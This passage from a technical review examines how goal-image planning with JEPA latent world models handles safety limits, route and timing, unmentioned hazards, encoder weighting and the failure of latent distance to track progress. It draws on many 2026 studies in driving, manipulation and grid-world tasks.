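The nearest thing to a safety penalty that researchers have tested on a JEPA planner is a set of hard limits. Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Shield*, parked simulated vehicles with a frozen LeWorldModel. The vehicle must not hit an obstacle, leave the permitted area or jackknife, meaning fold up against its own trailer. These requirements, they write, "concern physical motion and geometry, not similarity to a goal image". Their system therefore checks each plan in physical terms:

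1. The world model predicts the latent states that would follow from a candidate plan.
2. A small network turns those latent states into positions and angles of the vehicle.
3. Another network marks the unsafe areas in the current camera image.
4. The system widens the predicted path by a safety margin, which it derives from the largest prediction error on each of a set of held-out drives. With 99 drives and a tolerance of 10%, for instance, the margin is the 90th smallest of those errors, after scaling.
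5. It keeps only as much of the plan as the vehicle could follow and then stop safely, with the whole widened path inside the limits.

The planner builds its final plan by averaging good candidates, which creates a further risk. Two safe candidates might pass a pillar on opposite sides, and their average could hit it. Kim and colleagues therefore run the check on each candidate and again on the final plan.

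In the tractor-trailer task, the planner without the shield parked successfully in 60.4% of trials and broke a constraint in 34.4%. With the shield, it parked successfully in 82.3% and broke no constraints. Across all three tasks, the shielded planner had no violations in 288 trials. This is strong evidence for the shield in this set-up, although the true violation rate could still be as high as about 1%.

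The safety guarantee is probabilistic and holds only at the end of each block of actions, not during it. It also assumes that the unsafe areas stay still and that the new drive resembles the held-out ones. Kim and colleagues needed recorded vehicle positions and labelled images of unsafe areas to train the two networks, and their planner measures progress by predicted position instead of latent distance.

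This implements LeCun's proposal for separate cost terms as limits that a good match with the goal can't outweigh. Somebody still had to decide beforehand that obstacles and jackknifing matter. A shield trained on those labels wouldn't protect a vase, whereas an impact penalty is meant to cover objects that nobody thought to list.

### Route and timing in a driving test

The route can matter even when it causes no damage, as when a car reaches the right place by driving over the pavement without hitting anything. In *AD-E2E-JEPA*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested goal-image planning on 12,146 recorded road scenes from the NAVSIM benchmark. For each scene, the planner's goal was the camera frame recorded four seconds later, with a human driving. The planner used a terminal cost to choose among 256 or 8,192 ready-made driving paths.

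The benchmark scores the chosen path with

$$\text{score} = NC \cdot DAC \cdot DDC \cdot TLC \cdot \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,LK + 2\,HC + 2\,EC}{16}$$

The first four terms concern safety: avoiding at-fault collisions ($NC$), staying on the drivable area ($DAC$), driving in the permitted direction ($DDC$) and obeying traffic lights ($TLC$). The fraction is a weighted average of progress ($EP$), time to collision ($TTC$), lane keeping ($LK$) and two measures of comfort ($HC$ and $EC$). Each term runs from 0 to 1, and the benchmark reports scores out of 100. If a scene has no suitable neighbour for computing $EC$, the benchmark drops that term and divides the remaining weighted sum by 14.

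| Measure | 256 paths | 8,192 paths |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the safety terms | 67.3 | 72.9 |
| Score without them | 84.1 | 86.5 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 82.0 | 86.0 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 95.2 | 96.9 |
| Driving in the permitted direction | 94.4 | 96.7 |
| Extended comfort ($EC$) | 35.5 | 43.8 |
| Average distance from the goal at the end | 4.0 m | 2.8 m |

The safety terms lower the score by 16.8 and 13.6 points, mostly because the car leaves the drivable area. These gaps overstate the effect of choosing a bad route, for two reasons. The safety terms multiply the rest of the score and can never raise it, so some gap is inevitable. The car also ends some metres from its goal, and it may leave the road because it is heading for the wrong place.

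The results suggest that wrong endpoints explain a good part of the shortfall in the drivable-area score. An extra training loss reduced the average miss from 6.2 to 4.0 metres, but the drivable-area score barely changed, from 82.8 to 82.0. Nearly all of the improvement was along the road, while the sideways error stayed at 1.1 metres. When the planner had 8,192 paths to choose from, the sideways error fell to 0.8 metres and the drivable-area score rose to 86.0. A cleaner test would give the planner several paths that end at exactly the same spot, some of them over the pavement.

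Extended comfort is the best available evidence on timing. It compares plans for neighbouring moments and falls when they require abrupt changes in motion. A terminal cost doesn't reward the planner for making each plan continue smoothly from the last. The limited set of paths also lowers the score, which improved when more paths were available. Zhu and colleagues also trained a version of their network to copy human drivers. That version received a driving command but no picture of the future, and scored 88.7 on extended comfort and 93.7 on staying on the drivable area. The comparison is rough because the two systems choose their paths differently, but the human recordings evidently contained information about how to drive that the goal frame didn't supply.

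Zhu and colleagues added the human driver's actual path to the planner's candidates. The planner ranked it first in 53.8% of scenes with 256 candidates but in only 15.3% with 8,192, even though the overall score was higher with the larger set. A larger set contains more paths that end close to where the human's did, and the planner can tell them apart only by small differences in the predicted final frame.

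A separate check may also help. *Auto-JEPA* (2026) describes a driving system that retrieves 300 human driving paths from memory and uses a feasibility gate to screen out those likely to leave the drivable area. The system scored 98.3 for staying on the drivable area in an earlier version of the benchmark. But it follows a route command instead of a goal image and starts from paths that people drove, so the gate may not account for all of that score.

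### Pushing one cube among three

An instruction can specify the means through its verb. "Push the cube to the edge" and "lift the cube and put it at the edge" can lead to the same final picture. The Grounded World Model compares an instruction with a predicted clip instead of a single frame, so it could in principle distinguish pushing from lifting.

The pushing test by Li and colleagues comes closest to this question. Three cubes, each 4.7 centimetres wide, stood around a closed gripper with a narrow fingertip. Each instruction named the colour of the cube to push, and the cross-entropy method searched for the endpoint of a straight slide. Li and colleagues ran the search 100 times for each colour and carried out every selected slide in simulation. The named cube moved at least 3 centimetres in 153 of the 300 trials, or 51%. No other cube moved in any of them.

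The failures were therefore weak or missed pushes, not side effects, even though the instruction didn't ask the planner to leave the other cubes alone. This is encouraging, but the task made side effects unlikely. The gripper started in the middle and moved outwards in a straight line, so it would mainly disturb another cube by heading for the wrong one. The test shows that the planner chose the right direction, but not that it would go round an obstacle to avoid disturbing it. All the candidates were slides, so the test also couldn't show whether the word "push" would lead the planner to reject a lift.

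### Avoiding water that nobody mentioned

LAGO, which plans through a series of latent sub-goals, had to avoid hazards in Kingdom, a grid world where a knight's attempt ends if it steps into water. Barbeau and colleagues' example instructions, such as "reach the left of the dragon", don't mention the water.

The planning cost has no term for water either. LAGO most likely learned to avoid it from the expert demonstrations its sub-goals are trained on, though Barbeau and colleagues don't say so explicitly. An expert who reaches the dragon has avoided the water on the way, so the predicted sub-goals will tend to show the knight on dry squares. The layout changes each time, so the network can't just memorise one safe path.

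How often LAGO reached its goal depended on how many sub-goals it predicted along the way.

| Number of sub-goals | Success in Kingdom, ten steps from the goal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 18% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 4 | 70% |
| 5 | 78% |
| 10 | 84% |

With two sub-goals, the first is about five steps away, and the planner must find the path to it. With ten, there is a sub-goal for almost every step. The results for five or more sub-goals are too close to separate, given the small number of test layouts. Over longer distances, the quality of the sub-goals limited success. At 14 steps, LAGO succeeded in 39% of attempts with its own sub-goals and in 76% with ideal ones from the shortest safe path.

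The plain sum of distances never succeeded in Kingdom, but it worked in half of the attempts at the two-room task, which has a doorway to find but no water. Its failure in Kingdom resembles the vase grid, where summing the distances penalized the detour too heavily. But Barbeau and colleagues report only success rates, so some knights in Kingdom may have failed because they ran out of time or got stuck behind a wall, not because they drowned.

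If an agent learns how to reach a goal from demonstrations, the user doesn't have to list every hazard, but the demonstrations cover only hazards that the demonstrators knew about and avoided. If the owner of the kitchen has just varnished part of the floor, no earlier recording will show anyone walking around it. She would have to tell the agent to avoid it, and the published tests do not include instructions of that kind.

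### Order and force

Some steps must come in a certain order for physical reasons. A robot can't take milk out of a closed fridge, so a planner that looks far enough ahead can work out from the final picture that it must open the door first. Other sequences matter only to people, as when the owner wants the robot to cut the salad before the raw chicken if it uses the same board for both. The final picture shows the same bowl of salad, tray of chicken and clean board whichever the robot cuts first.

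A sequence of image or sentence goals can express that preference, but someone has to decide the order first, as people did for V-JEPA 2-AC's sub-goal images.

Force is harder to put into any of these goals. The arm readings that V-JEPA 2-AC receives don't include how hard the gripper presses. The camera shows force only through its effects, such as a dented carton, and a firm grip on a glass looks much like a gentle one until the glass breaks. A drawn path doesn't specify force either. The owner could ask the robot to be gentle, but a planner that compares the request with predicted images would still have to judge gentleness from those images. A separate limit based on a force sensor would be more reliable.

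## What the encoder ignores and what it overweights

A camera image barely shows whether a grip is firm. Some differences from the goal image are clearly visible but still have little influence on the planner, because the encoder determines how much each difference adds to the objective that the planner minimizes. These weights result from the encoder's training and are not chosen for the task.

The encoder can fail the kitchen's owner in three ways. It may leave out something she cares about, so that the latent state is the same whether the mug is clean or dirty. It may record the difference so faintly that the distance barely changes. Or sunlight on the counter, which is irrelevant to her request, may account for much of the distance. If the information is missing, no planning cost can recover it, and someone has to retrain the encoder. In the other two cases, a different planning cost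 might be enough.

### The cup and the arm

Suppose an encoder divides the frame into 256 patches, and the agent minimizes the number of patches that differ from the goal image. A cup covers 3 patches. If it stands in the wrong place, 6 patches differ: the 3 where it stands and the 3 where it should be. The robot's arm covers 30 patches, so if it is misplaced, 60 differ, as long as its current position doesn't overlap its position in the goal image.

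| Outcome | Cost |
|---|---|
| Cup and arm both as pictured | 0 |
| Arm as pictured, cup misplaced | 6 |
| Cup as pictured, arm misplaced | 60 |
| Both misplaced | 66 |

The owner wants the cup moved and doesn't care where the arm stops, so she would much prefer the third outcome to the second, but the planner ranks the second higher. It would reverse that ranking only if each cup patch counted more than ten times as much as an arm patch.

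A complete match still has the lowest cost, so the imbalance does no harm if the planner can find a plan that achieves one. With a short horizon, it often can't. Instead, it moves the arm to the pose shown in the goal image, which cuts the cost from 66 to 6. To fetch the cup, it would then have to move the arm away again, which adds 60 to the cost well before it can remove the remaining 6.

Real encoders mix information between patches, so the numbers are less exact, but the robot still affects the distance more than the object does. *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (2026) measured this in simulated manipulation tasks, using features from DINOv2, the encoder in DINO-WM. The researchers positioned the arm and the object independently. The patches that showed the robot filled about half the image but accounted for 72% to 79% of the squared distance. In all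 nine tasks with an object, moving only the robot's hand by 5 centimetres changed the distance far more than leaving the object just far enough from its target to fail the task.

The features did contain the object's position. A linear readout, which is a weighted sum of the latent numbers, located the object with an error of 0.14 to 0.77 times the distance that counts as success. But a planner using the plain distance between features solved none of six object tasks. Average success rose to 68% with a learned cost that scored the distance from hand to object before contact, and from object to goal afterwards. Ebert and colleagues had found that the arm dominates pixel differences, and these results show that pretrained features don't remove the problem.

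Poor predictions can also lead a planner to the wrong choice. To exclude prediction errors, *Slot-JEPA* (2026) computes the latent distance to the goal from the frames the robot actually reached. This distance tracked the hand's true distance from its goal less well for planners built on V-JEPA 2.1, a later version of V-JEPA 2, than for Slot-JEPA, whose latent state is organised by object. V-JEPA 2.1 succeeded in 35.2% of trials and Slot-JEPA in 86.1%. A different predictor raised V-JEPA 2.1 to 58.3%, so prediction errors evidently caused some of the failures and the latent distance probably caused others.

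### An encoder that lost the objects

An encoder can also ignore objects altogether. Before adding the extra loss used in their language experiments, Strohm and colleagues trained an unmodified LeWorldModel on SLIM, their test with a small pusher and small objects. It succeeded in 3 of 1,200 trials, although the same kind of model succeeds in 98% of trials on Push-T.

The fault was in the latent state. A network trained to locate the pusher from it was off by 163 pixels on average, barely better than the error of about 165 pixels from always guessing the pusher's average position. It couldn't locate the objects either. The planning objective varied by only about 0.1% of its mean across 1,000 random action sequences, so the planner had almost no basis for choosing between them.

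Strohm and colleagues attribute the failure to how little of the image changes. Random actions changed 0.37% of the frame per prediction step on SLIM, compared with 0.64% on Push-T. An encoder that ignores the pusher and the objects therefore loses very little prediction accuracy. The SIGReg term forces latent states to spread out, but any feature of the scenes can produce that spread. The researchers tested this explanation by varying the environment.

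| Version of SLIM | Share of frame that changes | Success, unmodified | Success with the extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.35% | 0.5% | 32.3% |
| Objects with twice the radius | 0.36% | 0% | 33.5% |
| Lighter objects, larger and faster pusher | 1.10% | 10.0% | 55.8% |
| The same changes, taken further | 1.65% | 53.0% | 59.5% |

Larger objects made no difference, because the pusher still rarely moved them. The unmodified model began to work only when its actions changed more of the frame. This is good evidence for the explanation, though it comes from one family of flat, simulated scenes.

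The extra loss uses inverse dynamics, which means working out an action from its effect. A small network $h$ receives two consecutive latent states and has to recover the action between them:

$$\lVert h(z_t, z_{t+1}) - a_t \rVert^2$$

An additional network is trained to predict the recorded action from a pair of latent states, which it can't do if the encoder has dropped the pusher. The full method also applies this training loss to predicted latent states. Over three training runs, it raised average success from 0.3% to 34.8% and made the pusher's position readable to within 8.5 pixels. When the recorded actions were shuffled so that each pair of latent states had the wrong action, success stayed at 0.2%. The improvement therefore came from the information in the actions and not from the additional network.

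The objects became readable too, which is harder to explain because an action determines how the pusher moves but not where the objects are. Strohm and colleagues present this as an empirical finding. A frozen DINOv2 encoder without the loss reached only 4.8%, so pretraining on varied images doesn't guarantee a latent state in which small objects influence planning.

### Readable but faint

Suppose a latent state has two numbers, the cup's position in metres and the brightness of a lamp on a scale from 0 to 10. A cup that is 30 centimetres out of place adds 0.09 to the squared distance to the goal, while a lamp that is one unit too dim adds 1. The state records the cup's position perfectly, but a planner minimizing this distance would give the lamp's error more weight.

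Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, looked for this effect in LeWorldModel. For pairs of frames, they measured the rank correlation between latent distance and distance in task state (the simulator variables that matter for the task). A correlation of 1 means both distances put the pairs in the same order, and 0 means no relation. On Push-T, a linear readout explained 92% of the variation in the task state, but the correlation between the two distances was only 0.13. In the cube task, the correlation was 0.00, although a readout could locate the cube almost perfectly.

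Their proof shows how this is possible. Take a latent state of $d_z$ independent numbers with bell-curve distributions. Let $d_q$ of them hold the task state, scaled down by a factor $\alpha$, while the rest have a spread of 1 and nothing to do with the task. The correlation between squared latent distance and squared task distance is then

$$\left(1 + \frac{d_z - d_q}{\alpha^4 d_q}\right)^{-1/2}$$

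A readout can undo the scaling exactly, however small $\alpha$ is, but the scaling still affects the distance. With 192 latent numbers, six of them for the task, the correlation is about 0.04 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.18 at $\alpha = 1$, when every number has the same spread. SIGReg pushes latent states towards this equal spread, so a task state with few numbers can have little effect on the distance even if it isn't scaled down.

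Hu and colleagues' remedy, SCALE, adds a training loss equal to 1 minus the correlation between the two kinds of squared distance, computed over 4,096 pairs of frames at each training step. The planner stays the same. As a control, they used the same task-state data to train a readout, which makes the state easier to recover but doesn't require the state to affect the distance. Each cell in the table gives the rank correlation, followed by the planning success rate averaged over search budgets from 30 to 9,000 candidate plans.

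| Task | LeWorldModel | With a readout loss | With SCALE | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.13, 63.9% | 0.18, 69.1% | 0.77, 68.3% | 0.70, 51.7% |
| Two-jointed arm | 0.18, 78.8% | 0.17, 80.0% | 0.53, 81.4% | 0.46, 73.3% |
| Cube | 0.00, 64.3% | 0.03, 68.4% | 0.56, 70.8% | 0.46, 62.5% |
| Two rooms | 0.41, 82.5% | 0.41, 83.3% | 0.77, 92.7% | 0.85, 98.2% |
| Maze | 0.52, 80.9% | 0.52, 78.7% | 0.80, 83.4% | 0.50, 90.4% |

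The two-room task gives the clearest support for the idea. The readout loss left the correlation unchanged and barely affected success, while SCALE raised both. Elsewhere, correlation and success are only loosely related. On Push-T, SCALE raised the correlation from 0.13 to 0.77 but success by only 4.4 points, and the readout loss achieved slightly higher success with a correlation of 0.18. The planner has to rank a few candidates near one goal, and a correlation over frames from the whole dataset only roughly indicates how well it can do that.

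Trials that start out already solved may partly explain how LeWorldModel scores 64.3% on the cube task with a correlation of zero. Hara and Suzuki (2026), in *Supervise What Decides Success*, drew 2,000 trials from a similar cube test and found that in 745 of them the cube started close enough to its target to count as a success. A planner could pass more than a third of such trials without touching the cube.

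### Things that move by themselves

Irrelevant detail doesn't always change which plan scores best. A curtain moving in the breeze adds the same amount to every plan's score, so the ranking stays the same as long as the predictions are accurate. The detail can still do harm during training, because a model that has to predict the curtain may fail to learn the small effects of the agent's actions.

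In *Dueling World Models*, Li, Fei and colleagues (2026), who are not the Grounded World Model group, measured this in a small grid world by adding cells that kept changing whatever the agent did. The average distance between the model's predictions for different actions from the same state fell from about 1.28 with no such cells to about 0.002 with 30. The training loss kept improving, so it didn't reveal the problem. The researchers could still recover the effect of each action from the model's internal numbers.

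They therefore split the predictor into two parts:

$$\hat z_{t+1} = B(z_t) + \left[\Delta(z_t, a_t) - \bar\Delta(z_t)\right]$$

$B$ predicts what will happen whatever the agent does, and $\Delta$ predicts the effect of a particular action. The average of $\Delta$ over the available actions is $\bar\Delta$. If $\Delta$ is 6.9 for moving left, 7.0 for waiting and 7.1 for moving right, subtracting $\bar\Delta$ gives −0.1, 0 and 0.1, which removes the large shared part and keeps the differences between actions.

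With 10 to 60 changing cells, planners using this model scored 0.92 to 0.93 at reaching goals, while the standard predictor fell to 0.57. Li and colleagues credit the gain to the split into two parts, not the subtraction, and they could not reproduce it on larger control tasks. The method also failed when the distracting cells moved with the agent's actions, as the shadow of a real robot's arm does. Every version then scored about 0.55 to 0.57.

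Another option is to build a latent space without the irrelevant detail. *Latent Projection for Latent Planning* (2026) reports better planning when the distance covers only some directions of the latent state. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) describes an encoder that places two scenes close together if they respond to actions in the same way, so a maze with a chequered background is encoded near the same maze with a plain one. The paper also proves a limit on how much such a background can change the planning cost. Ignoring the background is useful for finding the way through a maze, but the same kind of encoder would be at fault if the only difference between the current scene and the goal image was that the lamp was off in the goal.

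### A theorem about recovering the true state

These corrections might seem unnecessary with a good enough encoder. If the latent state were a faithful copy of the physical one, distances between latent states would be distances between real situations. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) proved in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* that training without labels can produce such a copy under certain conditions. LeWorldModel's SIGReg term comes from the LeJEPA method.

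The theorem concerns a world described by $N$ independent numbers $z$, such as joint angles and object positions. Each follows a bell curve, also known as a Gaussian distribution, and changes from one moment to the next by

$$z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta$$

where $\eta$ is fresh random noise and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the old value persists. The camera turns $z$ into an image in some unknown and possibly very complicated way, and the encoder turns the image into a latent state $h(z)$. Training minimises the average of $\lVert h(z') - h(z)\rVert^2$ while keeping $h(z)$ in an $N$-dimensional bell curve. Klindt and colleagues prove that this average can't fall below $2(1-\rho)N$, and that the encoder reaches the minimum only if

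$$h(z) = Qz$$

where $Q$ is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.

Nonlinear features of $z$ are harder to predict than linear ones. If $\rho$ is 0.9, a feature proportional to $z$ has a correlation of 0.9 with its value a moment later, compared with 0.81 for a purely quadratic feature and about 0.73 for a cubic one. Since the overall spread is fixed, the encoder can lower its loss only by raising these correlations, so any nonlinearity increases the loss.

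Rotations and reflections leave distances unchanged, so a goal 5 units away in the true state is also 5 units away in the latent state. Klindt and colleagues prove from this that the best plan in latent space is also the best plan in the true state. The result requires correct predictions and a cost that rotation doesn't affect. Distance to an encoded goal meets the second condition, because the rotation applies to the goal too.

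Among worlds whose variables are independent, keep the same overall distribution over time, and change by added noise, only Gaussian ones guarantee recovery of those variables up to a rotation. A further theorem shows that in a Gaussian world, small departures from perfect training cause only small errors.

To see what happens outside those conditions, the researchers trained encoders on images of a simulated arm with two joints. When the joint angles wandered at random as the theorem requires, the data covered the arm's poses evenly around a central one, and a linear function of the angles explained up to 95% of the variation in the latent state ($R^2$ = 0.95). When the images came from a trained agent reaching for targets, $R^2$ never exceeded 0.5. The lower score reflects distortion of the angles more than loss of information about them, because with the best spacing between frames, a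 linear readout from the latent state still explained about 80% of the variation in each angle.

The goal-directed episodes broke several assumptions at once, since the two joints also changed at different rates and their angles wrapped around. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the damage came from the missing bell curve. The planning test was simple and didn't require a planner to choose actions. It drew a straight line between the latent states of a start and a goal and looked up the arm pose nearest to each point on the line. With random exploration, the resulting paths were about as short as the ideal ones over 30 start–goal pairs. With goal-directed data, they were longer.

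Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting data by exploration resembling a random walk. Most robot recordings are of people carrying out tasks, and an arm moving at random through a kitchen would damage objects. But planning doesn't always require such faithful recovery. LeWorldModel, trained on goal-directed episodes with the same simulated arm, succeeds in 86% of trials when the goal is 25 steps away.

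Even if the encoder recovered every true variable perfectly, the distance in the theorem wouldn't reflect what the owner cares about. It scales the variables to the same spread and then weights them equally, so the lamp's brightness counts as much as the cup's height. If seven numbers describe the arm and three describe the cup, and all are wrong by one unit, the arm adds 7 to the squared distance and the cup adds 3. An objective that covered only the cup would be affected by rotation, so someone would have to find the latent directions that hold the cup's position. *DSReg* (2026) notes that each learned number may be a mixture of several true ones and describes a method for separating them up to their order and sign, but a person would still have to identify which ones belong to the cup.

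The theorem also assumes that the latent state has as many numbers as the world has variables, but a kitchen has far more variables than the 192 that LeWorldModel could hold. When Klindt and colleagues gave the encoder fewer than eight numbers in a test world with eight variables, it recovered some variables well and the rest poorly, instead of keeping a rough version of all eight. They say it is an open question which variables an encoder keeps.

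### Training the encoder on what matters

Defenders of latent planning can argue that these are training problems that supervision fixes, and the evidence partly supports them. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines inverse dynamics with state alignment, a loss that requires a network to predict the measured physical state from two consecutive latent states, since a single frame doesn't show velocity. The method uses these measurements only in training. All the models were trained without SIGReg except LeWorldModel, whose figures come from its original paper.

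| Task | LeWorldModel | Inverse dynamics only | Inverse dynamics and state alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms | 87% | 94% | 100% |
| Two-jointed arm | 86% | 63% | 85% |
| Push-T | 96% | 83% | 98% |
| Cube | 74% | 85% | 87% |

State alignment outperformed inverse dynamics in all four tasks, with the largest gains on the arm and Push-T. Each figure comes from only 50 problems, repeated with three training runs, so differences of a few points mean little.

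Hara and Suzuki studied which quantities the encoder should learn. In their stack task, a robot puts one cube on another, and a trial succeeded if the cube ended within 4 centimetres of its position in the goal image and the hand within 2 centimetres of its own. Linear readouts of the hand's position from LeWorldModel and three pretrained encoders had typical errors of 2.1 to 4.0 centimetres, above the 2-centimetre limit. Hara and Suzuki added a loss that trains such a readout on the quantities in the success criterion, and they discarded the readout after training. The next table shows the change in success rate on stack, in percentage points.

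| Quantities used in training | All trials | Only the hand had to move | The cube had to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand only | −1.3 | +5.9 | −8.2 |
| Cube only | −0.4 | −7.9 | +6.8 |
| Both | +5.1 | +9.1 | +1.2 |

Training on the hand alone made the robot worse at moving the cube. In trials that both this model and the original failed, the hand ended about 2 centimetres closer to its pictured position, while the cube stopped about 10 centimetres short. This looks much like the invented example of the cup and the arm, though Hara and Suzuki regard the mechanism as unresolved. Training on both the hand and the cube avoided the trade-off in this experiment. But Hara and Suzuki trained only one model per condition, and the gain ranged from 1.35 to 11.35 points across five versions of the stack model trained on both. With a frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder, the readout improved but success fell.

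Hara and Suzuki argue that the success criterion, not the designer, determines what the encoder should learn. But people write the criteria, and Hara and Suzuki wrote two of the five themselves, including the one for stack. They also tightened the hand's tolerance from 4 centimetres to 2 because many trials otherwise counted as successes before the robot had moved. The tighter tolerance makes sense for a benchmark, but like the cube test by Fu and colleagues, it rewards matching a detail of the image that most people wouldn't care about.

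Hu and colleagues also chose the task state for SCALE by hand, following what they call "a simple human prior". The choice doesn't have to be precise, since using every variable in the simulator instead changed success by at most 1.2 points in seven of eight comparisons and raised it by 2.6 in the other. But the simulator was built for the task, so its variables were already a short list of things that matter, such as the positions and speeds of the agent and the block, and no such list exists for a kitchen. Hara and Suzuki note that training on object positions with a real robot would also require motion capture or some other way to estimate them.

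Inverse dynamics comes closest to fixing this without a designer listing what matters, since it needs only the recorded actions. On SLIM, it restored information about the objects as well as the pusher. But it still assumes that what matters is whatever helps identify the robot's actions. The arm carries clean and dirty mugs with the same movements, so training on recordings of mugs being carried doesn't teach the encoder to keep the stain. If the owner's goal photograph shows a clean mug, the planner might then treat a dirty one as a perfect match. Engineers could add cleanliness to the training labels, but they would have to anticipate the need before the owner asked the robot to wash up.

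## Whether latent distance measures progress towards the goal

Even if the encoder preserves everything the kitchen's owner cares about, the planner can still get stuck. It needs a measure that falls as the agent gets closer to finishing, and the distance between two latent states often doesn't. Several research groups now blame this for many failures on distant goals, and consider the goal image adequate and the predictions often accurate enough. Their tests mostly use reachable goals that resemble the agent's training data, so impossible or unfamiliar goals can't explain the failures.

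### Near the goal, on the wrong side of a wall

Suppose a dot moves on a grid, one square at a time. A wall fills column 0 except for a doorway at row 5, dividing the grid into two rooms. The dot is at (−1, 0) and its goal is at (1, 0), just on the other side of the wall. Images of the two positions look almost the same, but the dot needs 12 moves to reach the goal: five up, two through the doorway and five down.

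Suppose also that the planner predicts every move perfectly and that its cost is the squared straight-line distance to the goal.

| Moves made along the route | Squared distance to the goal | Moves still needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 12 |
| 5 | 29 | 7 |
| 7 | 25 | 5 |
| 9 | 9 | 3 |
| 10 | 4 | 2 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 |

A planner that looks up to nine moves ahead finds no end position with a cost below 4, so it leaves the dot where it is. Replanning doesn't help, because the next search starts from the same square and has the same result. The planner has to look 11 moves ahead before moving the dot becomes the better choice. If the cost were the number of moves still needed, the first move up would reduce it from 12 to 11, and a planner that looked only one move ahead would reach the goal.

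Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Aim Short to Reach Far*, prove that a planner can stall like this forever, even with exact predictions and a perfect search. (They are not the group that proposed state alignment.) In their example, each state is a point $(s, s^2)$ on a parabola, and the goal is the point at $s = 2$. Each action increases $s$ by anything from 0 to 1/8, and the planner looks five actions ahead. The squared distance to the goal is

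$$D(s) = (s-2)^2 + (s^2-4)^2$$

From $s = -1$, the agent has to go down through (0, 0) before it can climb to the goal at (2, 4). Its starting distance is 18. Five full-sized actions bring it to $s = -0.375$, where the distance is about 20.5, and smaller advances also increase the distance. The lowest-cost plan is therefore to stay still, at this step and every later one. The planner would have to look 11 actions ahead to find a state with a distance below 18.

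### Changing the cost and nothing else

Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, looked for this fault in a reproduction of LeWorldModel on the TwoRoom navigation task. The planner reached 94% of goals taken from 25 steps later in a recording, but only 26% of goals from 100 steps later. Bad predictions were an unlikely cause of the drop, because the model's error when predicting 75 steps ahead was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moves, and the planner never looked more than 25 steps ahead.

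Singh then compared latent distance with true distance for about 7,000 pairs of positions.

| True distance (arena units) | Average latent distance |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
| 20–40 | 18.5 |
| 40–60 | 19.7 |
| 80–100 | 20.6 |
| 120–150 | 20.6 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

The latent distance is almost flat beyond 80 units and eventually falls, so a planner far from its goal can reduce it by moving further away. Consistent with this, 26 of the 37 failed attempts ended further from the goal than they began. A linear readout could still recover the dot's position from the latent state, with an average error of under 2 units.

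Singh kept the encoder, predictor and search unchanged and tried two new cost functions. One used the readout to turn both latent states into positions and measured the distance between those positions. The other used a small network that Singh trained on pairs of frames from the same recording to predict how many steps apart they were. Singh also tested both cost functions on the official LeWorldModel weights.

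| Planning cost | Extra cost when the wall is in between | Success, reproduced model | Success, original weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent distance | −4% | 26% | 14% |
| Distance between decoded positions | 0% | 88% | 70% |
| Predicted number of steps | +24% | 98% | 34% |

Each success rate is from 50 trials with goals 100 steps ahead. The second column comes from the reproduced model and compares pairs of positions that are the same straight-line distance apart. Latent distance was slightly lower across the wall. The predicted number of steps measured straight-line distance less accurately than the decoded positions did, but it worked better for planning, probably because it accounted for the wall.

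The two repairs came out in the opposite order on the original weights. Singh had first trained the step-counting network on encoded real frames, but a planner uses it to score predicted states, and the model with these weights predicted less accurately. The network's error was 74% higher on predicted states than on real ones. Training on both reduced the gap to 11%, and the 34% in the table comes from that version. The original distance did worst with both sets of weights, which is strong evidence that it was the main obstacle in this task. But TwoRoom is a very simple environment, and Singh had only one training run of each model.

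### Perfect predictions

*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) removed prediction errors from TwoRoom by running every candidate plan in the simulator and encoding the frame it led to. With goals 75 steps ahead, the planner using plain latent distance succeeded in 19% of trials, slightly below its 24% with learned predictions. When the planner measured distance along a graph instead, it succeeded in 100% of trials with exact predictions.

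In 11 trials with goals 25 steps ahead, the planner succeeded with learned predictions but failed with exact ones. In all 11 failures, the dot stopped beside the doorway, where moving towards the goal would first have increased the cost. The researchers suggest that errors in the learned predictions sometimes hid this increase.

The problem remains even with exact physical measurements. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) used the simulator as a perfect predictor on sixteen tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a drawer. The planner predicted five steps ahead, and its target was always a state a fixed number of steps further along an expert's demonstration. It succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps ahead and 41% when it was 20 steps ahead.

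This planner scored plans by the true positions of the hand and the object, so latent distance can't have caused its failures. They resemble the case of the dot behind the wall, because a gripper may have to move away from its target position before it can grasp something. With learned predictions and latent distance, success at 20 steps was 40%, almost the same as this planner's. It therefore seems that any distance that ignores the route can mislead a planner whose target is beyond its horizon.

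When the planner was given only an image of the finished task, extending its horizon from 5 to 30 steps raised its success rate from 30% to 47% with the same amount of computation, and to 52% with six times as much. Making the predictor 81 times larger while keeping the horizon at five steps didn't extend the range over which the planner could reliably distinguish an expert's actions from random ones.

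In *ATM*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose another cause. If moving left and moving right change the latent state in nearly the same way, all plans will score about the same, whatever distance is used. They measured how accurately a small network could recover an action from the latent states before and after it. Across three tasks, this accuracy tracked planning success much better than the model's prediction loss did. Their explanation also fits the earlier finding that an inverse-dynamics loss rescued LeWorldModel on SLIM. Both causes can be present, but indistinguishable actions can't be the main problem on TwoRoom, where changing the cost function alone nearly solved the task.

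### Measuring distance through familiar states

Plain latent distance does work at short range. For one TwoRoom goal, it ranked positions within 12 pixels almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.91 with the length of the shortest route. Over the whole arena the correlation was −0.17. You and colleagues blame the curved surface near which latent states lie, because a straight line between two distant states cuts across it instead of following it. They estimate the distance along the surface from many short hops:

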